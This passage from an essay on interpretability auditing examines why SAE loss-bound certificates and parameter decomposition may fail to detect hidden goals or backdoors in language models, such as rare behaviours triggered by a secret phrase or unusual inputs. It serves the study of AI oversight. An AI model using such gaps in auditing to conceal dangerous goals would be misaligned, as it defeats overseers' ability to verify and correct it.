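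The test is also easy to pass. Layer 20 can pass even though the proxy agrees with the original model's top prediction only 36% of the time. Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a tighter upper bound, 5.50 bits from 10,000 passages, compared with 7.92 through the SAE at layer 30. Calculating the bound through the SAE is useful only as a check on the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate does not cover whether individual latents are interpretable or what they cause.

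One of their experiments shows how easily an average can hide rare latents. At layer 30, they removed every latent that had been active fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 13% of the dictionary. The proxy's loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. But 89% of the test passages had used at least one of the missing latents, so the guaranteed limit rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits and became useless. The formula contains no information about what the missing latents did, so the limit has to cover the worst case for each of those passages. An auditor who wants to prove that a model is safe also has to allow for the worst case wherever latents are missing.

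Even an excellent certificate of this kind would provide little evidence about hidden goals. If a dangerous behaviour affects one token in a million and changes the loss there by the maximum of 17 bits, the average loss changes by only 0.000017 bits. With 10,000 test passages, the margin for sampling error alone is 0.75 bits, about 44,000 times as large. Reducing that margin to the size of the effect would take roughly 20 trillion passages, because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. The guarantee also applies only to text like the test passages, and a model with a hidden goal might act on it only when the input is unusual. To support a claim that a model has no dangerous goals, a certificate would have to limit the share of such goals that a search misses, not the average loss.

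### Should another decomposition replace SAEs?

A more ambitious response to these gaps is to stop trying to complete SAE dictionaries and divide the model up in a different way. Goodfire, which is optimistic about understanding models in depth, names linear parameter decomposition as one of the newer methods. An SAE describes the activations a model produces on particular text. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's weights into simple components that add up to the original:

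W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is to find components such that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. This approach appeals to people who want to prove that nothing is missing, because if the components sum exactly to W, every part of W belongs to some component, including the parts that matter only for a secret phrase. An SAE trained on text without the phrase doesn't guarantee this coverage.

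However, the error can return when someone uses the decomposition to explain an answer. An explanation that includes only components 1 and 2 leaves out (P₃ + … + Pₙ)h, just as an SAE leaves out e. The researcher has to show that this remainder doesn't affect the answer. An auditor could also overlook a dangerous component in a complete list, because a component that matters only after a secret phrase may look meaningless until somebody finds the phrase.

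Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A better decomposition improves the first step, but a claim that something is absent from the network depends on all three. They also say that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations, and they list building models that are easier to take apart as an alternative. That could help with future models, but not with those already in use.

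Goodfire argues that progress should be possible because researchers can see every weight and activation and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a brain. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't yet give an auditor a reason to trust a clean result. Goodfire itself says parameter decomposition is in its very early days. To replace SAEs in safety work, a new method would have to find planted goals that SAEs miss, in models large enough to matter.
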